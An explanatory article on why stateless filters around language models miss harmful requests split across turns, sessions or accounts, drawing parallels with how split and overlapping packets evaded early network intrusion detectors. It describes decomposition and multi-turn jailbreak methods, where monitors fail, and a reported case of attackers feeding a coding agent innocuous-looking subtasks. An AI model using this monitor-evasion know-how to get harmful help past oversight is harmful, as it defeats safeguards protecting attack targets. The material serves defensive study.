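# Stateless message filters and harmful requests split across conversation turns

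## What a filter sees: messages, conversations and packets

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run filters, which are separate programs that check users' messages or the model's replies and block material that breaks the company's rules, such as help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind, a stateless filter, checks each message without using any information from earlier ones. A person can get past it by spreading a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself. A stateful monitor can catch some of these requests because it also uses stored information about earlier messages.

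Engineers who guard computer networks faced the same problem in the 1990s. Their intrusion detection systems (IDS), software that watches network traffic or a computer for signs of attack, could miss an attack whose pieces travelled separately. So they made the software put the pieces back together before checking them.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model retains nothing between replies. A chat feels continuous because the software around the model resends the earlier conversation at every turn (one user message and the model's reply to it). OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, calls each request "independent and stateless". In its example, the programmer gets a sensible response to the word "Orange" in a knock-knock joke by sending the joke's two opening lines along with it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for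 the Claude models.

Both companies also offer to keep the history on their own servers, so the customer's program sends only what is new. This saves the programmer some work but changes little for the model. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input, and the whole conversation must still fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request.

The model reads the whole conversation each time it replies, while a stateless filter reads one message at a time. Suppose the host of an online party game bans the word "maple" and sets a filter to look for it in every message players send. A player sends the letters M, A, P, L and E in separate messages, then asks the model what they spell. None of the six messages contains the word, so the filter doesn't catch it, but the model can read all five letters in the conversation and answer.

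Commercial filters can work this way. *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that its filter checks all messages by default, but a developer can mark the part to check and have it skip most of the rest. In the guide's example, a user asks for two pop songs, gets them, and then asks for two heavy metal songs; the filter assesses only the last request. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that limits the check to the latest user message, and its documentation recommends this for better performance and lower cost. Sometimes the restriction is unintended. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report from the open-source web publishing project Drupal, describes two filters that receive the full chat history but inspect only its final entry.

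Other services check much more. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users that the automated checks on Claude Fable 5.2 cover "everything the model reads, not just your latest message", including files and web search results. Such a check doesn't need its own storage, because the history arrives with each request. It is still stateful in the sense used here, because earlier messages can change its decision.

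### Where filters sit

Researchers often call these filters guardrails, and much of the literature concerns their use against jailbreaks, inputs crafted to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these guardrails, sorts them by the stage at which they act. Some examine the user's input before it reaches the model, which also saves the computation needed to generate a reply. Some use signals from inside the model while it runs. Others inspect the finished response before the user gets it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted requests, uses the same scheme.

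In practice the stages overlap. An exchange classifier, for instance, judges a model's output together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier can also interrupt a reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns programmers that a refusal may arrive before any output or partway through a reply, in which case they should discard the partial output.

A provider can also analyze its logs of past conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a layer alongside its classifiers. Offline analysis happens too late to withhold a reply, but it leaves time to compare many conversations, and the company can still act against the account.

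All of these differ from the model's own refusals, which it learns in training and writes as part of its response. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal carries a machine-readable code, while the model's own refusal comes as ordinary text. The model has the whole conversation available when it answers, so it may decline a split request at the sixth message even though a stateless filter passed all six. Wang and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model also produces the harmful content.

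A test of one layer therefore gives little information about another. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company presents this as an improvement in the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also notes that its jailbreak section tests the model without the classifiers that surround it in production. Neither result measures how well those classifiers detect a split request.

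### Packets, streams and signatures

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry a header with the addresses of the sender and recipient. If a packet is too big for a link on its route, the network equipment or the sending computer can cut it into fragments. Each fragment carries its position in the original packet, which the recipient's computer uses to rebuild it.

Most web traffic has traditionally relied on a further layer, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). A web page or an email is usually much longer than one packet, and the packets that carry it may arrive out of order or go missing. TCP software on the sending side therefore numbers the bytes. The software on the receiving side sorts them by number, waits for the sender to resend anything lost, and passes an unbroken stream to the program that needs it. Reassembly means putting the pieces of a split packet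 or data stream back in order before reading them. A web server normally receives the finished stream and does not handle packets itself.

A network IDS typically sits to one side and copies packets as they pass. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed how attackers could evade such systems. It reports that most of these systems recognised attacks by signature analysis, which usually meant searching the traffic for a known piece of text. Its example is the string "phf", the name of a web server program that attackers were exploiting at the time.

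Suppose one packet ends in "p" and the next begins with "hf". The server's TCP software joins them, so the server receives "phf". An IDS that searches each packet separately finds no match, just as the party-game filter finds no "maple", because each checks only pieces of a string that the recipient receives whole.

### Four spans over which a request can be split

How much a monitor has to store depends on how far apart the pieces lie. They may lie within one message, across the turns of one conversation, across one user's sessions, or across accounts. A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context, separate from others even when the user is the same. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools.)

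| Span | How the letters of "maple" arrive | What a monitor must hold |
|---|---|---|
| One message | All five in one message, with other words between them | Nothing from earlier, but it must read the message as a whole |
| Turns of one conversation | One letter in each message | The conversation so far, or a running summary of it |
| One user's sessions | One letter in each conversation | A record for that user which outlasts each conversation |
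| Several accounts | One letter from each of five accounts | Records from many users, and a way to tell which belong together |

In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) describe a similar set of levels from the defender's side. Their monitors observe a single turn, a session, or several sessions together, and the way an attacker arranges a request determines the lowest level at which anyone could detect it. They group everything beyond one session together, but sessions under one account should be separated from sessions spread across accounts because they differ in linkage, the evidence that lets a service attribute several sessions or accounts to one actor. Sessions under one account share a login, but the service must find some other way to connect separate accounts.

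The bigger difference in the table is between the second row and the third. When all the letters arrive in one conversation, the model has the whole word, and its trained refusals have a chance to work. A multi-turn attack happens in this setting, with someone seeking harmful help by spreading or escalating a request over the turns of one conversation. When each letter goes to a fresh session, no copy of the model ever has the word, and the player assembles it on paper. In the same way, someone carrying out a decomposition attack divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and combines the answers outside the model. However good the model's judgement is, it can then be applied only to a fragment of the task.

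*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a real attack that was split into separate tasks. According to a 2025 disclosure by Anthropic, attackers used the company's coding agent against thirty targets, with an outside program giving the agent small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate agent sessions.

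A service may keep the full text of earlier messages, or much less. OpenAI has a safeguard called "safety context" that combines safety signals from a user's different conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which, typically, "no single message reveals" a harmful intention. Anthropic's system for handing refused requests to another model keeps even less. For about an hour, it stores the name of the model that took over and a hash of the conversation, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. It does not store the messages for this purpose. This is enough to route the next request correctly, but not to find "maple", because a hash can show that the same text has come back but not what the text was about. A monitor for split requests therefore has to keep some information about what earlier messages meant.

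### Measuring detection

Many filters produce a score, and someone has to decide what score should trigger action. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns a score for each safety check and leaves the developer to set the threshold.

For example, a monitor might score fourteen conversations on a scale from 0 to 1. Four are attacks, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Ten are harmless, and of these one scores 0.7, one 0.5, one 0.2 and the other seven 0.1. If the operator sets the monitor to flag everything above 0.55, it flags three of the four attacks and one harmless conversation.

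- Recall, the share of real attacks that the monitor flags, is 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, is 1 out of 10, or 10%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks, is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.25, recall rises to 100%, but the false positive rate doubles to 20% and precision falls to 67%. Because these figures change with the threshold, researchers often want one number for the scoring itself, usually the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting as half. The example contains 40 pairs of one attack and one harmless item, and the attack scores higher in 37 of them, so the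 AUC is 0.925. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If the same four attacks were mixed with 10,000 harmless conversations, with the threshold back at 0.55 and the same false positive rate, recall would still be 75%. But the monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms alongside its three correct ones, and precision would drop to 0.3%. An AUC computed on a balanced test set does not reflect this drop.

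Researchers also define the false positive rate differently. Wang and colleagues measure it over individual harmless queries, while Brown and colleagues measure it over conversations and count a conversation as a false positive if it contains any refusal. The two rates can differ greatly for the same filter. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of twenty messages has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

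Recall is similarly complicated when an attack takes many steps. Brown and colleagues count a whole campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests. Blocking the last request therefore counts as much as blocking the first, although the attacker may have nearly everything by the last one. For this reason, they also report time to detection, the number of turns the attacker completes before the monitor flags a harmful one.

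## How split packets got past the first network intrusion detectors

The Network Security Monitor was the first intrusion detection system to watch a network rather than the logs of a single computer, according to *L. Todd Heberlein*, a UC Davis profile of its principal architect. *Ethernet based Network Security Monitor* (1990) describes how it built profiles of how people normally use the network, then looked for departures from them. By January 1998, most commercial products relied on the simpler method of searching copied traffic for known strings. That month, Ptacek and Newsham of the company Secure Networks argued that this design was unsound, whatever strings the products searched for.

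### Working from a copy

Most computers ignore packets addressed to other machines, but a passive IDS copies all of them. An administrator can add one without changing the protected computers or slowing the network, and an intruder has no obvious way to send a packet that the IDS won't copy.

*Bro* (Paxson, 1998) describes a passive detector that Paxson built for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory had several thousand computers of many kinds, run by many different people, so it was very convenient that the detector required no changes to them.

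Ptacek and Newsham identified two basic problems with working from a copy. One is that packets don't always contain enough information for the IDS to predict what their recipient will do with them. A computer that has run out of memory discards incoming packets, and some operating systems accept malformed packets that others reject. A packet the IDS sees may also never reach the computer it protects, because the two are often at different points on the network.

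The other problem is that a passive IDS fails open. It only receives copies of the traffic, so when it crashes, the traffic keeps flowing unchecked. A good firewall fails closed because all traffic has to pass through it, so a crash cuts off the network behind it but leaves it protected. An attacker who can crash or overload a passive IDS can then attack the network as if the IDS weren't there.

### From single packets to whole streams

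The easiest detector to build searches each packet without keeping a record of earlier ones, so it misses any string split between two packets. In *Subterfuge attacks*, the section of the Bro paper on misleading a monitor, Paxson noted that such splits can be accidental or deliberate.

He then described better approaches. A detector can remember some recent text, such as the current line, and search it together with each new packet. This works until a packet goes missing or arrives out of order, leaving a gap that may hide part of the string. With full reassembly, the detector avoids such gaps by putting the data in order, as the recipient's TCP software does, and searching the unbroken text from the start of the connection.

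Reassembly is a lot of work. Ptacek and Newsham report that the code for it in 4.4BSD, a version of the Unix operating system, ran to more than 2,000 lines. Unlike the two computers in the connection, a passive detector has no practical way to request another copy of a packet it misses. It also can't easily tell whether the packet is lost or just late.

The detector also needs a rule for when to delete stored data, because keeping everything from some connections would take an enormous amount of memory. Paxson's rule relied on TCP's acknowledgements, in which the recipient reports how far it has received the stream without gaps. The recipient won't accept a replacement for any byte it has acknowledged, so the detector can search the acknowledged text and then delete it. The rule assumes that the attacker controls only one end of the connection. It also requires the detector to receive traffic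 in both directions, which may not happen if a site has several links to the internet.

### Insertion and evasion

Even with full reassembly, the IDS and the recipient may disagree about which packets to include.

In an insertion attack, the IDS accepts a packet that the recipient rejects. Ptacek and Newsham illustrated this with a web request for the phf program. The server receives the attack as "GET /cgi-bin/phf?". The IDS also accepts extra letters that the server rejects, so it sees a request for "pleasedontdetecttthisforme". Its search for "phf" finds no match because other letters separate the p, h and f.

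In an evasion attack, the recipient accepts a packet that the IDS rejects. In the same example, the IDS is left with "GET /gin/f", which matches no signature. Ptacek and Newsham considered evasion attacks the easiest to carry out and the most damaging to the accuracy of an IDS, because an attacker can conduct a whole session in packets that the IDS ignores. The products they tested were more often vulnerable to insertion.

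Making the IDS stricter can't solve both problems, because a stricter IDS accepts fewer bogus packets but also rejects more packets that some recipient will accept. The IDS has to handle packets the same way as the computer receiving them, but computers on the same network may handle packets differently.

Many of the disagreements came from ordinary bugs. For example, a packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that helps the recipient detect damage in transit. Most recipients discard a packet whose checksum is wrong, but some detectors never verified it, a bug that a programmer could fix. Ptacek and Newsham also listed nine ambiguities that an IDS could resolve only with information from outside the packet, such as the layout of the network or the recipient's operating system.

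### Pieces that overlap

Two of the nine are cases of reassembly ambiguity, in which two pieces carry different contents for the same position, so the monitor and the recipient may read different data. In Paxson's example, one version of a login command reads "USER nice" and the other reads "USER root", where root is the Unix administrator account with full control of the computer. A monitor that has copied both versions still has to determine which one the recipient used.

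When packets overlapped, the data that the recipient kept depended on its software. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and 4.4BSD replaced it with newer data in some positions. Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data when it rebuilt IP fragments but sometimes kept the newer data in a TCP stream. The same packets could therefore produce a harmless command on one computer and an attack on another.

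Overlapping fragments had already caused trouble for firewalls. Ziemba, Reed and Traina (1995), in *Security Considerations for IP Fragment Filtering*, explained that packet-filtering firewalls generally checked only the first fragment of a packet, because it contained the headers. They let the other fragments through because the recipient couldn't rebuild the packet if the first was blocked. But an attacker could make the first fragment so small that part of the TCP header fell into the second, or send a later fragment that overlapped the first and changed the header after the firewall had approved it.

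One existing proposal was for the firewall to store its decision on the first fragment and apply it to the rest. Ziemba and colleagues pointed out that this could fail if fragments arrived out of order or took different routes. They proposed a stateless rule instead, under which the firewall would discard any TCP fragment that begins at a position early enough to interfere with the important part of the header. They argued that normal traffic would never contain such a fragment. In a follow-up document, the Internet Society (2001) reported that an attacker could get past this rule by combining the two attacks.

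This problem is harder for an IDS because it searches the contents of the whole stream, so a rule that protects one small part of the header doesn't help much. Paxson's partial defence was to compare any repeated data with the stored copy and raise an alarm if they differed, but the alarm didn't show which version the recipient had accepted. He also suggested checking every plausible interpretation of the data. Bro did this for usernames typed with corrections, because different systems used different keys for deleting a letter.

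In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich later proposed a separate device to remove ambiguities from the traffic. But *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) found that three widely used detectors still reassembled some overlapping data differently from the operating systems tested.

### Denial of service

A denial-of-service attack on an IDS aims to stop it working or make it fall behind. Ptacek and Newsham argued that an IDS is especially easy to exhaust because it has to keep track of traffic for every computer on the network, while each computer handles only its own. An attacker can use up the IDS's processor time, memory, disk space or network capacity. Reassembly adds to the risk because the IDS has to store incomplete data while it waits for the rest, which may never arrive.

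Deleting connection records sooner saves memory but gives attackers another way to evade the IDS. In what Ptacek and Newsham called the "Sneakers" attack, after the film, the attacker pauses until the IDS has deleted its record of the connection and then continues. An IDS needs some time limit because an idle TCP connection can stay open indefinitely, but a patient attacker can wait until the limit passes.

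Some products also responded to attacks automatically, for example by having a router block the apparent source. Attackers could forge the source address of their traffic to make the IDS block an innocent computer, perhaps one that the whole site depended on. Ptacek and Newsham advised operators not to let their systems react automatically to arbitrary attacks.

Paxson expected attackers to target the monitor, Bro, and assumed they would have its source code. If Bro stopped unexpectedly, the script that ran it started a simpler program to record the same traffic. The intruder would escape immediate detection, but the laboratory could study the recording afterwards. The recording would miss a short period after the crash, so Paxson suggested adding a second machine that recorded all the time.

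### Four products on trial

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products: RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet, and NFR from Network Flight Recorder. NFR, still in beta, was a programmable monitoring engine that customers could turn into an intrusion detection system.

Each test used the same phf request and a target computer running FreeBSD 2.2, a descendant of 4.4BSD. Only the packets carrying the request changed. In almost every test, a program on the target printed whatever text reached it, so the researchers could compare this output with the IDS's alarms. If the target printed the request and the IDS raised no alarm, the IDS had missed an attack. If the IDS raised an alarm over packets that the target had discarded, the IDS had accepted data it should have ignored. Before the harder tests, the researchers confirmed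 that every product detected the request when it arrived normally.

| Product | Request sent one character per packet, in order | Request sent in IP fragments, in order | Packets with a bad TCP checksum, which the target discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | Detected | Missed | Accepted |
| NetRanger | Detected | Missed | Accepted |
| SessionWall-3 | Detected | Missed | Rejected |
| NFR | Detected | Missed | Accepted |

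All four products found the string when each character came in a separate packet, so they were no longer just searching single packets. But none of them found it in IP fragments, even when the fragments arrived complete and in order. A separate test confirmed that NFR could reassemble fragments, but it couldn't search a TCP stream that had arrived in them. The failure is hard to excuse, because Ziemba and colleagues had published their warning more than two years earlier, and Paxson described the use of fragments to elude monitors as well known among firewall specialists.

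The detectors also mishandled repeated and overlapping TCP data. RealSecure missed the attack whenever the test repeated a piece of the stream, and NetRanger missed it when the repeated pieces had different contents. SessionWall-3 and NFR resolved overlaps differently from the target.

Ptacek and Newsham concluded that every system was vulnerable to each of their attacks. The detailed results support this for evasion, because every product missed requests that the target received in full. The evidence on insertion is more mixed. SessionWall-3 passed all three tests labelled as insertion, but it lost track of a connection after accepting false opening packets that the target ignored, which fits the paper's definition of insertion. The published list contains no test of resource exhaustion, so the claim about denial of service rests mainly on the argument about passive design.

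The researchers also couldn't test NetRanger fully. It came only with its own expensive hardware, so they borrowed access from an organisation that already used it, tested it over the internet and had to leave out many of the tests. They warned readers not to rank the products by how many tests they failed, because a single bug could make a product fail a whole group of them.

### Honest traffic that looks like an attack

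Paxson had reached several of the same conclusions independently. In the 1999 revision of his *Bro* paper, he described the two papers as the first published discussions of how attackers could subvert a network IDS, and called Ptacek and Newsham's the more thorough. His paper added experience with live traffic. Bro had been running at the laboratory since April 1996, and by the revision the site was making about 1.2 million connections a day.

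Ptacek and Newsham had suggested that an IDS could warn administrators about abnormal packets, and they thought a connection made up entirely of overlapping pieces was almost certainly an attack. But Paxson found that smaller oddities of this kind appeared regularly in innocent traffic. Some faulty TCP software sent different data when it repeated a transmission, and some harmless fragments overlapped with conflicting contents. An alarm for conflicting data would therefore be triggered by both broken software and intruders, and Paxson wrote that telling them apart could be extremely difficult. His system, Bro, recognised more than 70 kinds of unusual behaviour. On a typical day it added several thousand entries to its anomaly file, even with duplicates suppressed, and sent about 40 immediate notifications, most of them about innocuous events.

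## How network defences came to keep state

Because alarms about odd packets were unreliable, engineers looked for ways to make the monitor read the same data as the recipient. Most of these required network equipment to store more information about past traffic, which gave attackers a new target.

### Connection tables in firewalls

Early packet-filtering firewalls admitted or blocked each packet based on its header alone, which made replies hard to handle. When an employee opened a web page, the firewall had to admit the reply from outside without admitting everything else. A common rule let in any TCP packet whose header marked it as part of an existing connection, but the firewall couldn't verify the mark, and an outsider could put it on any packet.

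Stateful inspection replaces that rule with a table of current connections. When a computer inside the network opens a connection, the firewall adds an entry to the table, and it admits packets from outside only if they match an entry. The Israeli company Check Point popularised the technique and its name with FireWall-1 in 1994.

*Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* (Dharmapurikar and Paxson, 2005) describes a device that reassembles TCP streams and keeps a small entry for each connection. The entry holds the addresses and port numbers of the two computers, the number of the next byte expected from each, and a mark showing whether both sides have agreed to the connection. With space for details of one gap in the data, an entry takes 32 bytes, so 512 MB of memory can hold 16 million of them. The device discards any packet that matches no entry, unless it requests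 a new connection.

An attacker can try to fill such a table with connections that never get past the opening request. Dharmapurikar and Paxson dealt with this by deleting unfinished connections first. Restarts cause a different problem, which Handley and colleagues called the cold start. The table is empty after a restart, and one early design then cut off every connection already in progress. If the device instead creates an entry for any unfamiliar packet, an attacker can flood it with unfamiliar packets. Handley and colleagues' device would normally create these entries. When memory use suggested an attack, it would create them only after receiving traffic from a computer inside the network, which they assumed to be trustworthy.

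The table doesn't cover the content of permitted connections. A company with a public web server has to let strangers connect to it, so a request for the phf program can arrive over a valid connection.

### How much memory reassembly needs

A monitor has to reassemble the content to search it, and whenever a packet is missing, the monitor must store everything that arrives after the gap. Dharmapurikar and Paxson measured how much storage this takes. They recorded traffic at the internet links of two universities, a research laboratory, a supercomputer centre and a company, each with between 3,000 and 50,000 computers.

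Gaps were common, affecting roughly 3% of connections at some sites and 10% to 20% at others. But most closed within a hundredth of a second, and nearly all needed less than 10 KB of storage. Even at the busiest site, the data waiting behind gaps never exceeded 560 KB in total. Some of the recordings lasted only five minutes, so they left out many long connections, which may have more gaps. The largest recording didn't have this weakness, and its results were mostly similar.

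Reassembling honest traffic therefore takes little memory. However, a hostile sender can deliberately leave a gap and keep sending the data that follows it. Bro stored this data until it ran out of memory and failed.

Dharmapurikar and Paxson designed their device to sit directly in the path of the traffic so that it could delay or discard packets, which a passive IDS can't do. Vendors call such a device an intrusion prevention system. It allowed each connection one gap and limited the data waiting behind it. A limit of 25 KB would have been enough for about 95% of the gaps in the recordings. Each outside computer could also have only one connection with a gap at a time. Legitimate outside computers rarely needed more, so the rule mainly forced an attacker to use many computers.

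If the memory fills up anyway, the device deletes a block of data at random, because an attacker could learn to evade a predictable rule. The deleted block will usually belong to the attacker, whose data fills most of the memory.

Deletion is dangerous if the device has already forwarded the data. The attacker could later fill the gap, and the recipient would read text that the monitor had never searched. The device must then end the connection, even if it belongs to an honest user. To make this rarer, the device holds back the first two packets after a gap and forwards them only when a third arrives. If it has to delete them before that, the sender just sends them again. (TCP software needs three such packets to notice a loss quickly, so holding back two does little harm.)

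The paper also estimates how many computers an attacker would need. Suppose C computers, each sending r bytes per second, have filled a memory of M bytes, in which honest connections occupy only L bytes. Each attacking connection holds about M/C bytes. When the device deletes one of its blocks, it ends the connection and frees all of that space. The attackers together send rC bytes per second, so they refill the space in M/(rC²) seconds and force another deletion. Because a random deletion hits honest data with probability L/M, the rate is:

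honest blocks deleted per second ≈ rC²L / M²

Doubling the number of attacking computers quadruples the damage, and doubling the memory cuts it to a quarter. This holds only if the attackers can fill the memory. With 512 MB of memory and a limit of 25 KB per connection, that takes about 20,000 computers. If the attackers have many more, each computer can keep fewer than three packets waiting and avoid losing its connection, and the damage then grows in proportion to the number of computers. At least 85% of the gaps in the recordings had fewer than three packets waiting, so most of the honest connections affected would slow down but survive.

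These are calculations from recorded traffic, not results from a device under attack. The design also lets some data through unsearched. If a missing packet reaches the recipient by another route, the recipient acknowledges it, and the device then releases the data it was holding without a search because its copy of the stream is incomplete.

Commercial products were slow to solve even the basic problem of attacks split across packets. *Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) tested three recent systems and found that packet splitting could still work against them, although duplicate and overlapping packets had become less effective.

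### Rewriting the traffic

When pieces of a stream conflict, Paxson's idea of checking every plausible reading soon becomes impractical because the readings can multiply quickly. In an example from Handley and colleagues, an attacker sends two versions of each letter in a four-letter word. The monitor then has 16 possible words to check, and each additional letter doubles that number.

They proposed a normaliser, a device that sits in front of both the IDS and the recipient and rewrites the traffic so that it can be interpreted in only one way. It keeps a copy of the data that the recipient hasn't yet acknowledged. If a later packet has different contents for the same position, the normaliser overwrites them with the original. In Paxson's example, if "USER nice" arrives first, the normaliser changes the later "USER root", so both the IDS and the recipient get "USER nice". It also reassembles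 IP fragments and forwards the complete packet, splitting it again if a link inside the network requires it.

Handley and colleagues looked for ambiguities by going through the packet headers field by field, and they listed more than 70 corrections. Many affect only malformed packets, which the normaliser can discard or repair without harming anyone. Others interfere with legitimate uses of the network:

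| Correction | Ambiguity it removes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low hop limit, the number of routers a packet may still pass through | The packet may reach the IDS but expire before it reaches the recipient | Traceroute, a tool that uses low limits to map a route; a packet caught in a loop may also circulate forever |
| Clear the "don't fragment" mark | A router inside the network may discard a large packet that the IDS has already read | The method computers use to find the largest packet a route can carry |
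| Remove optional header fields | Recipients may interpret the packet differently | Some tools for diagnosing connection faults |

Each site would have to decide which losses it could accept. Handley and colleagues worried that people undervalued these features and would give them up for short-term convenience.

A normaliser must also determine when it can delete its record of a connection. TCP has a reset packet that ends a connection abruptly, but the packet may get lost or the recipient may reject it. A device that deletes the record too early can't interpret any traffic that follows, and one that ignores resets accumulates records of closed connections. The proposed solution was to send the recipient a second packet after each reset. The recipient must reply differently depending on whether the connection is still open, so the normaliser can use the reply to decide whether to delete the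 record.

In a test that copied packets within a computer's memory, Handley and colleagues processed 100,000 packets per second with their program, norm. They estimated that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction. Storing unacknowledged data becomes a bigger burden on faster links. Cheng and colleagues describe reducing this burden by storing hashes of the data, since the normaliser only has to detect whether a repeated piece has changed. But the sender may legitimately divide the data differently when repeating it, so the new pieces may not correspond to the stored hashes. In *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*, Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008) called reliably detecting changes in repeated data a particularly challenging part of normalisation.

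Handley and colleagues confined their work to the layers that carry data across the network, because an IDS can't determine the state of every program that receives the data. Programs can also interpret the same bytes differently, so a request can be ambiguous even when the stream of bytes isn't. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's web server, which accepts a backslash in place of a forward slash in an address, and the Apache server, which doesn't.

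### Matching the detector to the recipient

Another approach leaves the traffic unchanged and gives the IDS information about how each recipient will interpret it. For example, if a recipient keeps the first version of any overlapping data, the IDS can do the same.

An administrator can enter this information by hand, but a large site has many computers and their software changes. Cheng and colleagues compare two automatic methods. In active mapping, a program sends test packets to each computer and infers its behaviour from the replies, but firewalls may block the packets and busy routers may lose them. Passive fingerprinting infers the operating system from a computer's ordinary traffic. It creates no extra packets, but the traffic may not provide enough evidence. Both methods have trouble when several computers share one address or addresses move between computers.

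The detector also needs an accurate description of each operating system's behaviour. Novak and Sturges published the standard descriptions in 2005 and 2007. They tested all the ways two pieces can overlap and found seven patterns of behaviour for IPv4 fragments and six for TCP data, as Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*. (IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer versions of the Internet Protocol now in use.) Two widely used open-source detectors, Snort and Suricata, adopted these descriptions and let the administrator assign one to each address. Zeek, formerly called Bro, applies a single policy to all recipients and can raise an alarm when pieces overlap.

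Matching avoids the side effects of normalisation because the traffic reaches the recipient unchanged. But its accuracy depends on correct descriptions of how operating systems handle overlaps, and operating system developers are free to change that behaviour.

### Banning overlaps

A protocol's designers can remove an ambiguity by specifying what a recipient must do. The specifications for IPv4 and TCP allow overlapping data and don't state which version the recipient should keep. The main IPv6 specification has banned overlapping fragments since 2017, and a recipient that finds any overlap is supposed to discard all of that packet's fragments. A monitor that follows the same rule doesn't have to guess which version the recipient kept.

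The rule does little harm to honest users, since a sender doesn't need to produce overlapping fragments, but it is hard to get every operating system to comply. *Overlapping data in network protocols* reports that Di Paolo and colleagues tested versions of Linux, Windows and BSD in 2023 and found that none followed the rule fully. The paper's own tests showed the same pattern. When it tested each kind of overlap separately, every operating system still accepted at least six of the nine kinds in IPv6.

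The ban also doesn't cover TCP data carried inside IPv6 packets. TCP can't simply prohibit overlaps, because a sender that repeats a lost packet may create one. It could prohibit repeated data that differs from the original, but to enforce this, the recipient would have to keep a copy of recent data for comparison.

### Searching for pieces of a signature

As networks became faster, some engineers questioned whether a monitor had to reassemble every connection to catch the few that hid an attack. *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* (Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi, 2006) proposed Split-Detect, a method that reassembles only suspicious connections.

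It first cuts each signature into pieces. A sixteen-byte signature, for example, becomes four pieces of four bytes. A fast chip searches each packet for any complete piece, and a match sends the rest of the connection to a slower processor that does full reassembly. To avoid a match, an attacker has to split every piece between packets. A packet from the middle of the signature can then contain at most three bytes of one piece and three of the next, or six bytes in total.

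Such small packets can be a sign of an attack, but legitimate programs send them too. The chip therefore counts small packets that are out of order or very close together in the stream, and diverts the connection when the count is high enough. It also copies every small packet to the slower processor, which will need the earlier parts of the signature if the chip diverts the connection later. Varghese and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an attacker can't get a complete signature past the two stages.

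They tested the method on recorded traffic. On a backbone link, with 40-byte signatures cut into four to eight pieces, the fast chip kept entries for 4% to 7% of connections and diverted 6% to 11% of packets. On traffic from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with slightly different settings, it kept entries for 21% of connections but diverted less than 2% of packets. The tests used no actual signatures, so they left out connections that the chip would divert because harmless text happened to match a piece. The paper gives the example of "HELO", a standard greeting between mail servers. A piece with those four letters would divert every mail connection that used the greeting.

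The method's assumptions are a greater obstacle. It handles fixed strings and some simple patterns, and it may raise an alarm when the first and last pieces of a signature are missing. It fails if overlapping data can conflict, because a large packet may then contribute only one byte to what the recipient reads. Varghese and colleagues therefore wanted TCP software on every recipient to compare overlapping data and end the connection if it differed. They suspected, but didn't prove, that no network device could detect such conflicts without storing information about nearly every connection.

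Split-Detect saves memory in the network partly by requiring every recipient to use a little more. It also does not protect against an attacker who rewrites the attack in a different form, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues point out in methods of this kind.

### Old descriptions and new operating systems

*Overlapping data in network protocols* tested how well detectors matched current operating systems, nearly two decades after Novak and Sturges finished their work. The researchers first listed all nine ways in which two pieces can overlap. In one, the pieces cover exactly the same positions. In the other eight, they share only a start, share only an end, overlap partly, or lie one inside the other, and each of these four arrangements has two versions, depending on which piece arrives first.

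The team sent all nine to recent versions of Windows, Linux, FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Solaris, with different contents in the two pieces. A standard service on each computer echoed back the data, which showed which version the computer had kept. The team then sent the same packets past Snort, Suricata and Zeek, with rules that raised a different alarm for each possible reading. They set Snort and Suricata to the most suitable description for each operating system.

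FreeBSD and OpenBSD behaved identically, which left four families of operating systems and 36 combinations for each protocol. The table shows the number of combinations in which the detector and the operating system disagreed.

| Detector | IPv4 fragments | IPv6 fragments | TCP data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 8 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Snort | 4 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Zeek | 9 of 36 | 28 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

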